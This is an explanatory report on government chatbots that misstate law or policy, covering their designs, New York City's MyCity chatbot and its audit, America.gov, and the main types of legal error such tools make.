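# Government chatbots that misstate law or policy: cases, liability and safeguards

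## What are government chatbots, and how do they answer questions about the law?

A government chatbot is a computer program that a public body uses to answer people's questions, either in typed conversation or through a set of guided steps. Tax agencies, immigration services and city governments run these programs on their websites and in their apps, usually around the clock. Many of the questions are about law, even if they do not sound like it, such as when a tax return is due, whether a visa allows work, or which permit a café needs. When the Canadian government tried out a tool called AI Answers on general pages of its website, visitors asked 2,866 questions in sixteen and a half days. Canada.ca (2025) reported that 38% of them concerned immigration, work permits and visas, with smaller shares about employment insurance, pensions and tax accounts.

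A wrong reply to a question about the law can cause someone to lose money, a benefit or their immigration status. A misstatement can be a false reply, or a true one that leaves out a condition or exception that matters to the person asking.

The term "official chatbot" covers the tools of national agencies, local governments, courts, regulators and quasi-public bodies. Quasi-public bodies are organisations outside government that do public work, such as a company that runs a benefits helpline under contract or a non-profit landlord that lets social housing. A chatbot can be official even if a private supplier built it, since public bodies often buy the software and put their own name on it. The term excludes ChatGPT and the help bots of tax-software companies, which have no official standing even when they answer questions about tax. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's misstatement, Moffatt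 v. Air Canada, concerns a private company, so how far it applies to public bodies is debatable.

### Four designs

Government chatbots differ most in how their answers are written. Three common designs use only sentences that people wrote in advance, while in the newest, software writes the answer when the user asks a question.

The simplest government chatbots give scripted replies. The first version of Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) chatbot, was a rule-based program that answered frequent and straightforward questions from pre-determined scripts, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, runs a more elaborate version. According to the technical record HMRC published in June 2025, content designers write the replies in advance. The AI, a language-recognition program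 built on 28,575 sample questions, only chooses the reply that fits what the user typed. If it finds no confident match, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase or offers a choice of likely meanings.

When US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) launched its virtual assistant, Emma, in December 2015, it described Emma as a tool that answers in plain English and takes users to the relevant pages of the agency's website (USCIS, 2015). *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), a study of such tools across the US federal government, calls Emma a "sorting" model. A user who typed "Where is my visa?" got a list of visa categories. Choosing the fiancé visa brought up a short explanation and opened a web page on green cards for the fiancés of citizens, with tabs on eligibility, how to apply, and the underlying statutes and regulations. The agency supplied the explanation and the page,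 and the software selected which ones the user saw. The explanation sometimes left out a warning that appeared on a later page.

The Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is a decision tree, a fixed set of questions in which each reply leads to another question or to an answer. It grew out of a program that the IRS gave its telephone staff in 2008, because they had been looking things up in printed publications and sometimes giving callers conflicting answers. The program supplied the questions to ask and the answer to read out. The IRS released a public version in 2010. The topics now listed on the IRS's *Interactive Tax Assistant* page include gambling winnings and jury duty pay. Blank and Osofsky give the example of a taxpayer who wanted to know, in early April 2020, when her federal return was due. After answering a few questions about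 residence and refunds, she would read that the pandemic had moved the deadline to 15 July. If she had replied that she would be living abroad on 15 April, she would have been asked more questions. The IRS wrote every question and every possible answer, and her replies determined which answer she reached.

A chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a chosen set of documents and passes what it finds to a large language model (LLM), an AI model that writes text in reply to a prompt. The LLM then composes an answer from those passages, so no official writes the reply. On 16 October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot for business owners as part of its MyCity website (Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised business owners trusted information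 from more than 2,000 of its web pages (The City, 2024). In March 2025 the chatbot was expanded to cover city services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) repeats the outlet's earlier finding that some replies would have led businesses to break the law.

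The British government's counterpart is GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, reported on a first trial with an OpenAI model in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). It launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026, now using Anthropic's Claude model. Canada has also moved away from scripted chatbots. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) replaced its old chatbot, Charlie, with a generative version in November 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025).

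A tax lawyer can, with patience, read every outcome of a decision tree before the public sees it, but agencies lose that control when they switch to a RAG system. Officials wrote the source pages, a company trained the LLM and the designers wrote its instructions, but the wording of the answer is new, and the user may be the first person to read it.

### One question, step by step

An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. The Government of Canada's *CANChat*, a page about a chatbot for civil servants, explains that such a tool works from patterns and does not think or understand as a human does. An LLM does not look facts up unless its designers connect it to a source, so it can produce a fluent but false sentence, called a hallucination. RAG is meant to keep the fluency while basing the content on documents the agency trusts.

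Suppose the taxpayer from the IRS example types "When is my tax return due?" into a RAG chatbot that works from a tax agency's web pages.

1. Before she asks anything, the agency has chosen which pages the chatbot may use. Software has cut them into passages and turned each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The software turns her question into numbers by the same method and looks for the passages that lie closest to it. This is semantic search, which the Government Digital Service, in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), names as one half of its system. It can find a passage headed "Filing deadlines" although her question contains neither word.
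3. The software assembles a prompt from the agency's standing instructions, the handful of passages it found and her question.
4. The LLM writes a reply, a word or part of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of everything before it. If the passages give a date, the date will very probably appear.
5. She reads a sentence or two, usually with links to the pages from which the passages came.

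A chatbot's answers depend heavily on the standing instructions in step 3. The official record of the British system, *GOV.UK Chat*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the designers ask the LLM to ignore its earlier training data and use only GOV.UK content. Asking does not guarantee that it will, because the patterns from training are still in the model, which needs them to write English. The government's user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), therefore says the tool minimises the risk of hallucinations and advises people to check the linked pages.

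Errors in step 2 can be harder to notice. If the search retrieves the passage on the ordinary deadline but misses the one for people living abroad, the LLM can accurately restate the passage it was given and still mislead a taxpayer overseas. With the decision tree, she would first have had to answer a question about where she lives.

### Law, guidance and decisions

A chatbot does not make law, whatever its design. The law consists of statutes, regulations and the court rulings that interpret them. Guidance is a public body's explanation of the law. A decision applies the law to one person's case and comes from an official with the legal power to make it.

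US rules on citizenship show the difference. A permanent resident who wants to become a citizen must normally have lived in the country continuously for five years. Under the federal regulations, which Blank and Osofsky quote, an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless the applicant can convince the immigration service otherwise. In the guidance on its website, USCIS says more plainly that such an absence "may disrupt" continuous residence. If a woman spent eight months abroad with a sick relative, the officer handling her application decides whether the absence counts against her, and no web page or chatbot can settle that beforehand.

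Some guidance also ranks above other guidance. The IRS requires its employees to follow what it publishes in the Internal Revenue Bulletin, a weekly official journal, and tells taxpayers they may rely on it. The Interactive Tax Assistant's answers are not published there, and US courts have held that informal guidance cannot change what a tax statute means. Few people who ask a chatbot about a deadline will know this. Blank and Osofsky argue that because most people have no lawyer to read the sources for them, the government's explanation binds them in practice, whatever its formal rank. That seems right, and it is the main reason a misstatement in guidance can do real damage.

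Agencies also distinguish general information, which is the same for everyone who asks, from advice, which applies the rules to one person's circumstances. The Government Digital Service wrote in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), its announcement of the launch of GOV.UK Chat, that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". HMRC says the same of its assistant. The Canada Revenue Agency, in *CRA's online chat services*, limits its new chatbot to general questions, gives "When are individual taxes due?" as an example of a good one, and directs questions about a person's own account to a human agent.

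The line between general information and advice is hard to maintain because people usually ask about their own situation, with questions such as "can I" and "do I have to". Governments encourage such questions. When the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promoted GOV.UK Chat, her first example was a parent trying to find out "what childcare you're entitled to", according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Entitlement depends on income, working hours and the child's age. The IRS goes further and describes its decision tree as giving answers "specific to your individual circumstances", which is very close to what an ordinary person means by advice.

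### Why agencies adopt them

Governments adopted chatbots mainly because they were struggling to answer their phones. In the fiscal year 2024–25 the CRA received 32.2 million calls, of which 10.4 million reached an agent, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Callers waited 31 minutes on average, and only 18% got through within 15 minutes. USCIS call centres were taking over a million calls a month when its chatbot, Emma, appeared in 2015. At the IRS, after years of budget cuts and then the pandemic, a caller in January 2022 had roughly a one in nine chance of getting an answer. Once built, a chatbot can handle another conversation at very little cost. The pandemic made this more appealing, and by June 2020 nearly three quarters of US states had a chatbot, many of them built in days.

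Agencies have other motives too. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires US federal agencies to communicate with the public clearly and concisely, and officials told Blank and Osofsky that many people will not read complex legal requirements. Britain's Government Digital Service cites survey figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults reported using AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. It concludes that people now expect a conversational reply instead of having to search 80,000 pages of guidance.

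The public has used these tools. Emma was already receiving an average of 456,000 questions a month in English in 2016, according to a USCIS blog post, *Emma* (2016). The CRA gave more recent Canadian figures in its briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The totals below count different things, so they show scale but cannot be ranked.

| Chatbot | Recorded use | Period | Source |
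|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | over 35 million inquiries | launch to 2020 | Blank and Osofsky |
| Interactive Tax Assistant | over 5 million visits | 2020 | Blank and Osofsky |
| HMRC's digital assistant | 5.48 million interactions | tax year 2024/25, to 6 March 2025 | HMRC |
| CRA's generative chatbot, trial version | over 1.5 million questions | April to August 2025 | Canada Revenue Agency |
| GOV.UK Chat | over 15,000 questions | 26 March to mid-May 2026 | Government Digital Service |

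It is less clear whether all this use reduces phone calls. USCIS acknowledged that Emma had not substantially reduced them; people seemed to treat it as one more way to get the same information. In Canada, about 80% of calls to the CRA concern the caller's own account, which a general chatbot cannot help with. HMRC's assistant passed 909,000 users to human advisers in the same eleven months, about one for every six interactions. HMRC welcomes the 20% fall from the year before as a sign that more people are helping themselves. That may be true, but transfers would also fall if more users gave up or left satisfied with a wrong answer.

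Governments are still introducing chatbots. Singapore began testing one for official information in August 2026, with an assurance that it would not replace helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, using Google's AI and more than 29,000 official sources. The site only gives information for now, but the government plans to let people use it for forms, applications and renewals from 2027 (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026).

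## Which official chatbots have misstated the law, and what happened next?

New York City's MyCity chatbot is the best-documented case of an official chatbot misstating the law. Reporters, lawyers and city auditors tested it, and the city kept it online for more than two years. Two US federal chatbots have also drawn complaints, though mostly for other kinds of failure.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

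When New York City Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023, his office called it a pilot and the first citywide AI chatbot. The city offered it as a resource on "compliance with codes and regulations" and on how to avoid violations and fines, so legal questions were central to its purpose. It drew on information from the city's Department of Small Business Services, and the city told visitors it was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note on the same page warned that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content".

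At a panel discussion in March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner of small business services, said the city's chatbot had "garnered trust". He alluded to the Air Canada case, in which an airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and added, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* later quoted his remarks from a recording of the panel.

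The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, gives the fullest account of the errors in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of an investigation it first published on 29 March 2024 with two local newsrooms, The City and Documented. Its reporters asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, restaurant owner or shopkeeper might ask. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal-aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then ran her own test and got the answers on lockouts and rent limits in the table below. The minimum wage error comes from The Markup's later summary of its 2024 tests.

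| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes. Landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, because no city rule requires businesses to take it | No. A city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept cash |
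| What is the minimum wage? | No correct figure | $16 an hour in the city in 2024 |
| Must employers tell staff about schedule changes? | No rules on this | The city does regulate it |
| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes, by implication | No. The Federal Trade Commission, a national consumer regulator, forbids it |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
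| Is there a limit on residential rent? | No | Yes, for the many rent-stabilised homes in the city |

None of these rules is obscure. Black called the housing rules fundamental pillars of the city's policy, and a restaurant owner would need the rules on cash, tips and wages in the first week of trading. The errors also recurred when questions were worded differently. The chatbot said a restaurant could go cash-free, and when asked about a shop, it answered "Yes, you can make your store cashless in New York City", according to Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out ‘dangerously inaccurate’ information*. The Markup's reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

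The links the city recommended for checking answers gave users little protection. Many answers had no links, and a cited source could make a false answer look sound. For example, Quartz noted that the chatbot cited the city's own information on payroll and tip reporting when it told The Markup that a boss could take a share of tips.

The chatbot answered the housing voucher question inconsistently, which made the problem hard to identify. Section 8 vouchers are federal subsidies that pay part of a low-income tenant's rent, and since 2008 New York has banned landlords from turning away tenants who use such assistance. The chatbot gave a reporter at The Markup the correct answer, but when ten staff members then asked the same question separately, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz later asked it a version of the question and got the correct answer.

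Ten wrong answers out of ten is a small test, but an informative one. If the chatbot had been answering that question correctly even a quarter of the time, and each attempt was independent, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about 6%. So the error was probably frequent at that moment. Even so, a landlord, or an official checking the tool before launch, could have asked the question once on another day and found no problem.

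Further errors emerged within days. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break*, reported tests that the Associated Press ran on 3 April. The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut off dreadlocks. It also said that businesses could put their rubbish out in black bags and did not have to compost, which contradicted two of the city's best-known waste policies. It said that a restaurant could serve cheese nibbled by a rodent, provided it assessed the damage and informed the customers.

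The cheese answer got attention because it was absurd, but it was probably among the less dangerous ones, since few restaurant owners would believe it. The answer on vouchers was short, confidently worded and plausible, and many landlords would have welcomed it.

### The city's response

Adams conceded on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but left it online. He said he had passed the investigation to the team and told them to fix the problems. He defended releasing an imperfect tool, saying, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes in its early days and then improved. A spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the city agency responsible for the chatbot, said it had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers.

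The mayor's argument has some merit, because developers cannot anticipate every question and real users find failures that internal testing misses. Microsoft, whose AI service the city used, had said much the same about its own Bing chatbot the year before. But learning from public use depends on users noticing and reporting errors, which is hard for people who ask a government chatbot about the law because they do not know the answer. A landlord misinformed about vouchers, for example, may not find out for years.

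Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington told the Associated Press that people trust government more than they trust companies, and that officials should consider the damage if someone follows bad advice. Other cities had chosen more cautious designs. Los Angeles's chief information officer, Ted Ross, said his city closely curated the content its chatbots used and did not build them on large language models.

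New York replaced the small note on the page with a more prominent description of the chatbot as "a beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". The city now asked visitors to double-check information and not to treat responses as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot on 2 April whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

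The chatbot's answers also varied. Patrick Tyrrell, a tenant attorney, asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and published a screenshot of the chatbot's unqualified no. Reporters then entered his exact question twice and got two responses quite different from his, one of which included a disclaimer that the chatbot was "not a lawyer". They took this as a sign that the city might be altering the system, though a model can also give different answers to the same question without being changed.

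The Markup reported that over the following months the city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would handle. However, the March 2025 expansion added articles from 311, the city's general enquiry service, on topics such as parking and rubbish collection, so a chatbot that had already misstated business law had far more subjects to cover. By early 2026 visitors had to accept a statement of its limitations before using it.

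### What the auditors found in 2025

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published an audit of the whole MyCity website project on 30 December 2025. The project had cost more than $100 million, and the chatbot was a small part of it. The auditors used the agency's weekly reports from July and August 2025 and ran their own tests.

Unlike those of 2024, most of their examples are refusals and inconsistencies, and few are outright false statements of law. Users who asked about rubbish collection schedules, business licences or cash assistance, all of which the chatbot should have covered, got a message that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics". The agency had analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had left 23 of them unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. Those 48 questions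 may not be typical, but the failures were on basic matters.

Small changes in wording, or just repeating a question, could also determine whether a user got help. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from the property line, the chatbot declined to answer, but it gave a detailed response when they asked again in the same words. A question about summer camps got a useful answer when it ended "for 5 year old kid" but not when it ended "for kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the outcome. The auditors warned that this would do the most harm to people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

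If the city did tighten the chatbot's limits after the 2024 investigation, it seems to have replaced some wrong answers with no answer. That is usually an improvement, because someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. It still fails people who ask easy questions about benefits they need, and the auditors' repeated questions suggest that the chatbot had no consistent rule for when to decline.

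OTI reported that the chatbot's accuracy was over 95% week after week, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors disputed this, saying OTI had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded instead of the number of questions people asked, which was larger. They calculated that using the number of questions would have given a rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

The accuracy rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people ask 100 questions, the system records 92 of them, and reviewers pass 88 answers as accurate. Dividing 88 by the 92 recorded questions gives almost 96%, but this leaves out the unrecorded ones. Dividing by all 100 gives 88%, but this counts every unrecorded question as a failure, which may be too harsh. OTI's rate also left out answers that its reviewers had labeled "Room for Improvement", and the reviewers were agency staff.

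Both percentages are averages over all questions, so they don't show how the chatbot performed on questions of law. It could score well overall by answering correctly about opening hours and bin collections while doing poorly on tenancy rules and wages. People asked the chatbot a little over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 35 a day. If 5% of the answers had been inaccurate, the rate that OTI's own claim allows for, the chatbot would have given about 110 wrong answers in those two months.

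OTI and the auditors had a similar disagreement over user ratings. Only 70 people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in those two months, and 50 of them, or 71%, were dissatisfied. OTI said negative feedback stayed around 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by the total number of questions. The auditors correctly objected that this counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. But 71% is not a reliable estimate either, because annoyed people are more likely to click. Ratings also measure whether users liked an answer, not whether it was correct, so a shop owner wrongly told that she could stop taking cash might well have clicked "thumbs up".

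The auditors also doubted the agency's monitoring. The August report they received listed no inconsistent responses, although they had easily found some by asking the same question twice. OTI officials acknowledged the inconsistency and attributed it to the nature of generative AI. In its written reply, the agency accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". But the auditors had not claimed to measure an error rate from their tests, and they stated that the results could not be projected to the chatbot's answers as a whole.

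One of the audit's seven recommendations was that OTI conduct structured red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The agency answered that it already did so and reviewed responses weekly. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail for the auditors to judge whether anyone had looked for inaccurate answers. The test did not prevent the errors on vouchers and cash that reporters found the following March. OTI rejected all seven recommendations and, according to the New York City Comptroller's summary of the audit, *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), chose to make no changes. It also had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, where it had been for two years.

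### Closure, cost and known harm

A change of mayor ended the chatbot. Zohran Mamdani took office on 1 January 2026, and at a 28 January press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap, he named the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, but acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap. The Markup noted that building the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and that the running cost was unclear.

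The chatbot was offline by 4 February. The Comptroller's audit had come out a month earlier, but the mayor's spokesperson credited the journalism, saying that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the reports by The Markup and The City and brought them to him as a way to save money. The removal was a budget decision, and it came about 22 months after those reports first appeared. According to Vice, the notice that replaced the chatbot began "The Chatbot beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website.

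According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, a follow-up audit by the state comptroller found that, as of April 2026, OTI was still developing its process for assessing AI risks and city agencies were not reporting clearly on the AI tools they used.

No one is publicly known to have acted on a wrong answer from the MyCity chatbot. The Markup wrote in 2024 that it was hard to know whether anyone had, and neither its later reports nor the Comptroller's audit identified anyone who had. The closest thing to a user complaint came from Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of New York restaurants and bars. He said a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies, so the owner had recognised them.

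The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. Many of the false answers would have harmed someone other than the person who asked. If a landlord read that he could refuse vouchers and turned a family away, the family would not have known that a city chatbot was involved. A waiter who lost part of her tips would have blamed her employer. The landlord and the employer would have had little reason to admit that they had broken the law. Someone fined for running a cash-free café had a better reason to complain, but would have had to remember where the idea came from and, ideally, have kept a copy of the answer.

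### Two federal chatbots

On 29 September 2026, the day it opened, the US government's America.gov chatbot gave accurate answers that contradicted President Trump. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 presidential election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. The chatbot answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. It also referred to the Department of Defense, a name that Trump has replaced with "Department of War". While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the site began to refuse "political questions".

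Some observers suspected that the administration had interfered. The chatbot continued to contradict other claims by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), so the change did not remove everything that might embarrass him. The episode involved no misstatement of law, but it shows how fast an official chatbot's behaviour can change, since America.gov stopped answering a class of questions within hours. New York could have blocked questions about housing vouchers while it worked on a correction. Five days after the investigation appeared, its chatbot was still giving false answers about employment and waste rules. Blocking a topic is much easier than making the answers on it reliable, which is a reason to do it first.

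America.gov has also given wrong answers on health. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong (Gounder 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). The site promises answers "only from official government sources", which for health include agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. A chatbot that accurately repeats an official page will still mislead people if the page is wrong, and checking its answers against that page will not reveal the error. The New York case was different, because the city's rules on vouchers and cash were clear and the chatbot got them wrong.

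A phone chatbot at the Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, did not answer a caller's question at all, KFF Health News reported. The caller, a Maryland man named McGing, was asking on his son's behalf how to prevent overpayments, which the government can later demand back. Whatever he said, the chatbot gave stock answers to more general questions, and pressing keys did nothing. Eventually it malfunctioned and transferred him to an agent.

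McGing used to work for Social Security, so he could tell that the stock answers did not fit. A caller without that background might have mistaken a general answer about benefits for an answer to a specific question about overpayments. Former officials and long-time observers of the agency told KFF Health News that the Biden administration had tested the product and judged it not yet ready, and that the Trump administration then introduced it.

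### Who found the errors, and who heard about them

In each of these cases the public learned of the problem from outsiders, most of whom already knew the subject. Black directs housing work at a legal-aid organisation, Tyrrell represents tenants, Gounder is a doctor and McGing had worked for the agency he was calling. The Markup's reporters could look up the rules and compare them with the chatbot's answers. New York's agency found faults through its weekly reviews in 2025, but it shared those reports with auditors and did not publicise them.

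The known errors are therefore likely to be a skewed sample. Many lawyers and campaigners will test a chatbot's answers on New York tenancy law and publicise the bad ones, but far fewer people watch for errors about food cart permits. There is also less scrutiny of tools in smaller cities without investigative newsrooms, and of omissions such as those Blank and Osofsky found in the immigration chatbot Emma, where each sentence may be true. To make the news, an error usually has to be both serious and easy to explain in a headline. Systematic tests, such as the Canadian audit of Charlie and the British government's trials of GOV.UK Chat, do not depend on errors attracting public attention.

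Reports of errors were not enough to make any of these agencies withdraw its chatbot promptly. New York's chatbot ran for 22 months after the first reports, and America.gov stayed online with a narrower range of political answers. Officials set out to correct the faults while the public kept using the tools. Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad the errors are and how quickly officials correct them. In New York, auditors were still finding basic failures more than a year later.

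No report or audit describes an agency contacting people who might have received a wrong answer. This would have been difficult in New York, where the city had said it would review questions to improve the chatbot but would otherwise delete the data within 30 days. That was a sensible privacy rule, but it made users hard to trace. The city could still have published a correction without using personal data. It knew from 29 March 2024 that its chatbot had been giving the wrong answer on vouchers, tips and cash, and it could have listed the correct rules at the top of the page. Instead, it added a general warning that responses might be inaccurate or incomplete. A landlord who had asked about vouchers in February and returned in April would not have learned from this warning that the chatbot had been wrong about his question.

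## Why does a chatbot built on official text still get the law wrong?

Restricting a chatbot to official text keeps out the errors of the wider internet, but the chatbot can still get the law wrong. The text may omit the rule or its exceptions. The software may misunderstand what the person needs to know, fail to get the facts the rule depends on, miss the passage that governs the case, or draw the wrong conclusion from that passage.

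| Error | What goes wrong | Designs at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | The official text omits an exception or presents unsettled law as settled | All |
| Narrow reading | The answer fits the words of the question but misses what the person needs to know | Mainly those that accept typed questions |
| Missing facts | The answer depends on a fact that nobody has supplied | All |
| Retrieval failure | The search returns a wrong, outdated or incomplete passage | Those that search documents |
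| Generation failure | The software writes something that the passages do not support | Those that use an LLM to write |

Simplification, narrow reading and missing facts all caused errors in government tools before any of those tools used an LLM.

### Simplified guidance

Blank and Osofsky coined the word "simplexity" for official explanations that make the law look clear and simple when it is complex or unsettled. In one of their examples, a car salesman who wants to get an MBA and become a manager asks the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant whether he can deduct the cost. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or his employer. He answers no, because the dealership has no formal requirement, and after a few more questions the tool tells him that the expenses are deductible. The answer doesn't mention that the IRS has often fought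 such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others.

A more basic problem for the salesman is that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, a 2017 law. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses a later version of the example, in which the taxpayer has just started a job at a large company. The tool asks whether the expenses relate to a business or employment "already established" when the course began. The taxpayer has a job, so they answer yes and read that the cost is deductible. The same answer mentions the rule against employee deductions only further down.

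The IRS's *Topic no. 513, Work-related education expenses* lists the people who may be able to deduct these expenses. They include the self-employed, armed forces reservists and certain performing artists, but not ordinary employees. If a degree costs $50,000, a taxpayer with a 22% marginal tax rate who stopped reading at "deductible" would expect to save $11,000 and might enrol because of it.

The tool's questions contribute to the error. As Cauble points out, "trade or business" and "already established" sound like everyday phrases but have technical meanings that courts have had to work out. The taxpayer unknowingly answers a legal question, and the tool treats their guess as a fact.

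Simplification can also cost people money by making the law look stricter than it is. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, the parents of a student with a swimming scholarship ask whether it counts as income. The tool asks how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. She has to swim in competitions and may have to help with fundraising, so they choose "All", and the tool tells them that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the student would keep it even when unable to take part. The tool never asks about this, so the family may pay tax they do not owe.

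Agencies have reasons for writing this way. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that people in usability tests read an answer and then asked a question it had already covered, so the officials concluded that they had to cut the text. Cauble acknowledges that extra detail can also confuse people it does not apply to.

An agency can change people's conclusions considerably by leaving information out. Cauble surveyed people about a man with breathing difficulties whose doctor advised him to leave a city full of wildfire smoke. Of the 176 people who read an extract from an IRS publication, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the cost of the trip, compared with 53% of the 174 who went through the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions. The law here is uncertain, so neither conclusion was clearly wrong. But the publication includes a warning for all readers that a trip for general health is not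 deductible even if a doctor advises it, while the tool shows this point only to users who give a certain earlier answer.

A RAG chatbot inherits these omissions from its source pages and then shortens the text again. The usual tests may not reveal the problem. The Government Digital Service measures GOV.UK Chat's groundedness (how well the retrieved passages support its statements) and its factual accuracy. Both measures compare the answer with GOV.UK content, not the underlying statutes, so an answer that repeated an oversimplified page could pass both.

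### Questions read too narrowly

A person who asks about the law may not know which legal issue to worry about. Blank and Osofsky imagine a US permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative. She asks Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma replied that permanent residents are free to travel and that an absence of less than a year usually does not affect their status.

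That is a fair answer about permanent residence. But eight months away can also break the continuous residence she would need to become a citizen, and the reply did not mention citizenship. Emma had classified her question as one about permanent residence and given the answer for that category.

The agency's website warned that an absence of more than six months could break continuous residence, but the warning was several steps away from the chatbot's reply. One link below the reply led to a text about physical presence, which requires most applicants for citizenship to have spent at least 30 of the previous 60 months in the country. With an eight-month trip and no others, she would have 52 months and might feel reassured. The text mentioned continuous residence only as a separate requirement, and the warning itself was on the web page that opened underneath. Another page also had the relevant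 text, but inside a tab labelled "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", which someone leaving for eight months has no reason to open.

The same reply could also frighten people unnecessarily. During the pandemic, some permanent residents spent more than a year abroad, and Emma's reference to one year implied that they might have lost their status. A border agency spokesman told reporters that officers took travel disruption into account case by case. Emma did not mention this discretion, so a resident who could have returned might not have tried. A lawyer could have explained both the rule and the chance of an exception.

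LLMs interpret typed questions far more flexibly than Emma did, but they can still answer a related question instead of the one asked. In an example from *LEXam* (2025), a test based on 340 law exams, models were asked whether a particular statute applied in deciding if an agreement was valid, but they explained which law governed the agreement's validity. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. The permanent resident's case is harder, because her question was clear and the answer addressed it.

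### Facts nobody asked for

GOV.UK Chat gave an answer about heating payments that was right for some pensioners and wrong for others. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation that explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May 2026 and describes the test in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The tester asked whether they had to return their winter fuel payment, which helps pensioners with heating costs and which those on higher incomes have to pay back through a tax charge. The tester mentioned a pension of £33,000 but did not mention any other income. The chatbot's reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

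The charge applies to people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, and a pension may be only part of that. With invented figures for other income, the same question has different correct answers:

| Pension | Other taxable income | Total | Must pay it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £33,000 | None | £33,000 | No |
| £33,000 | £1,500 in part-time wages | £34,500 | No |
| £33,000 | £4,000 in rent | £37,000 | Yes |

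The chatbot had apparently found the right guidance, because its reply went on to suggest checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the correct page. LITRG worried that people would read only the first line. A reply beginning "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" would have been almost as short, and true for all three pensioners.

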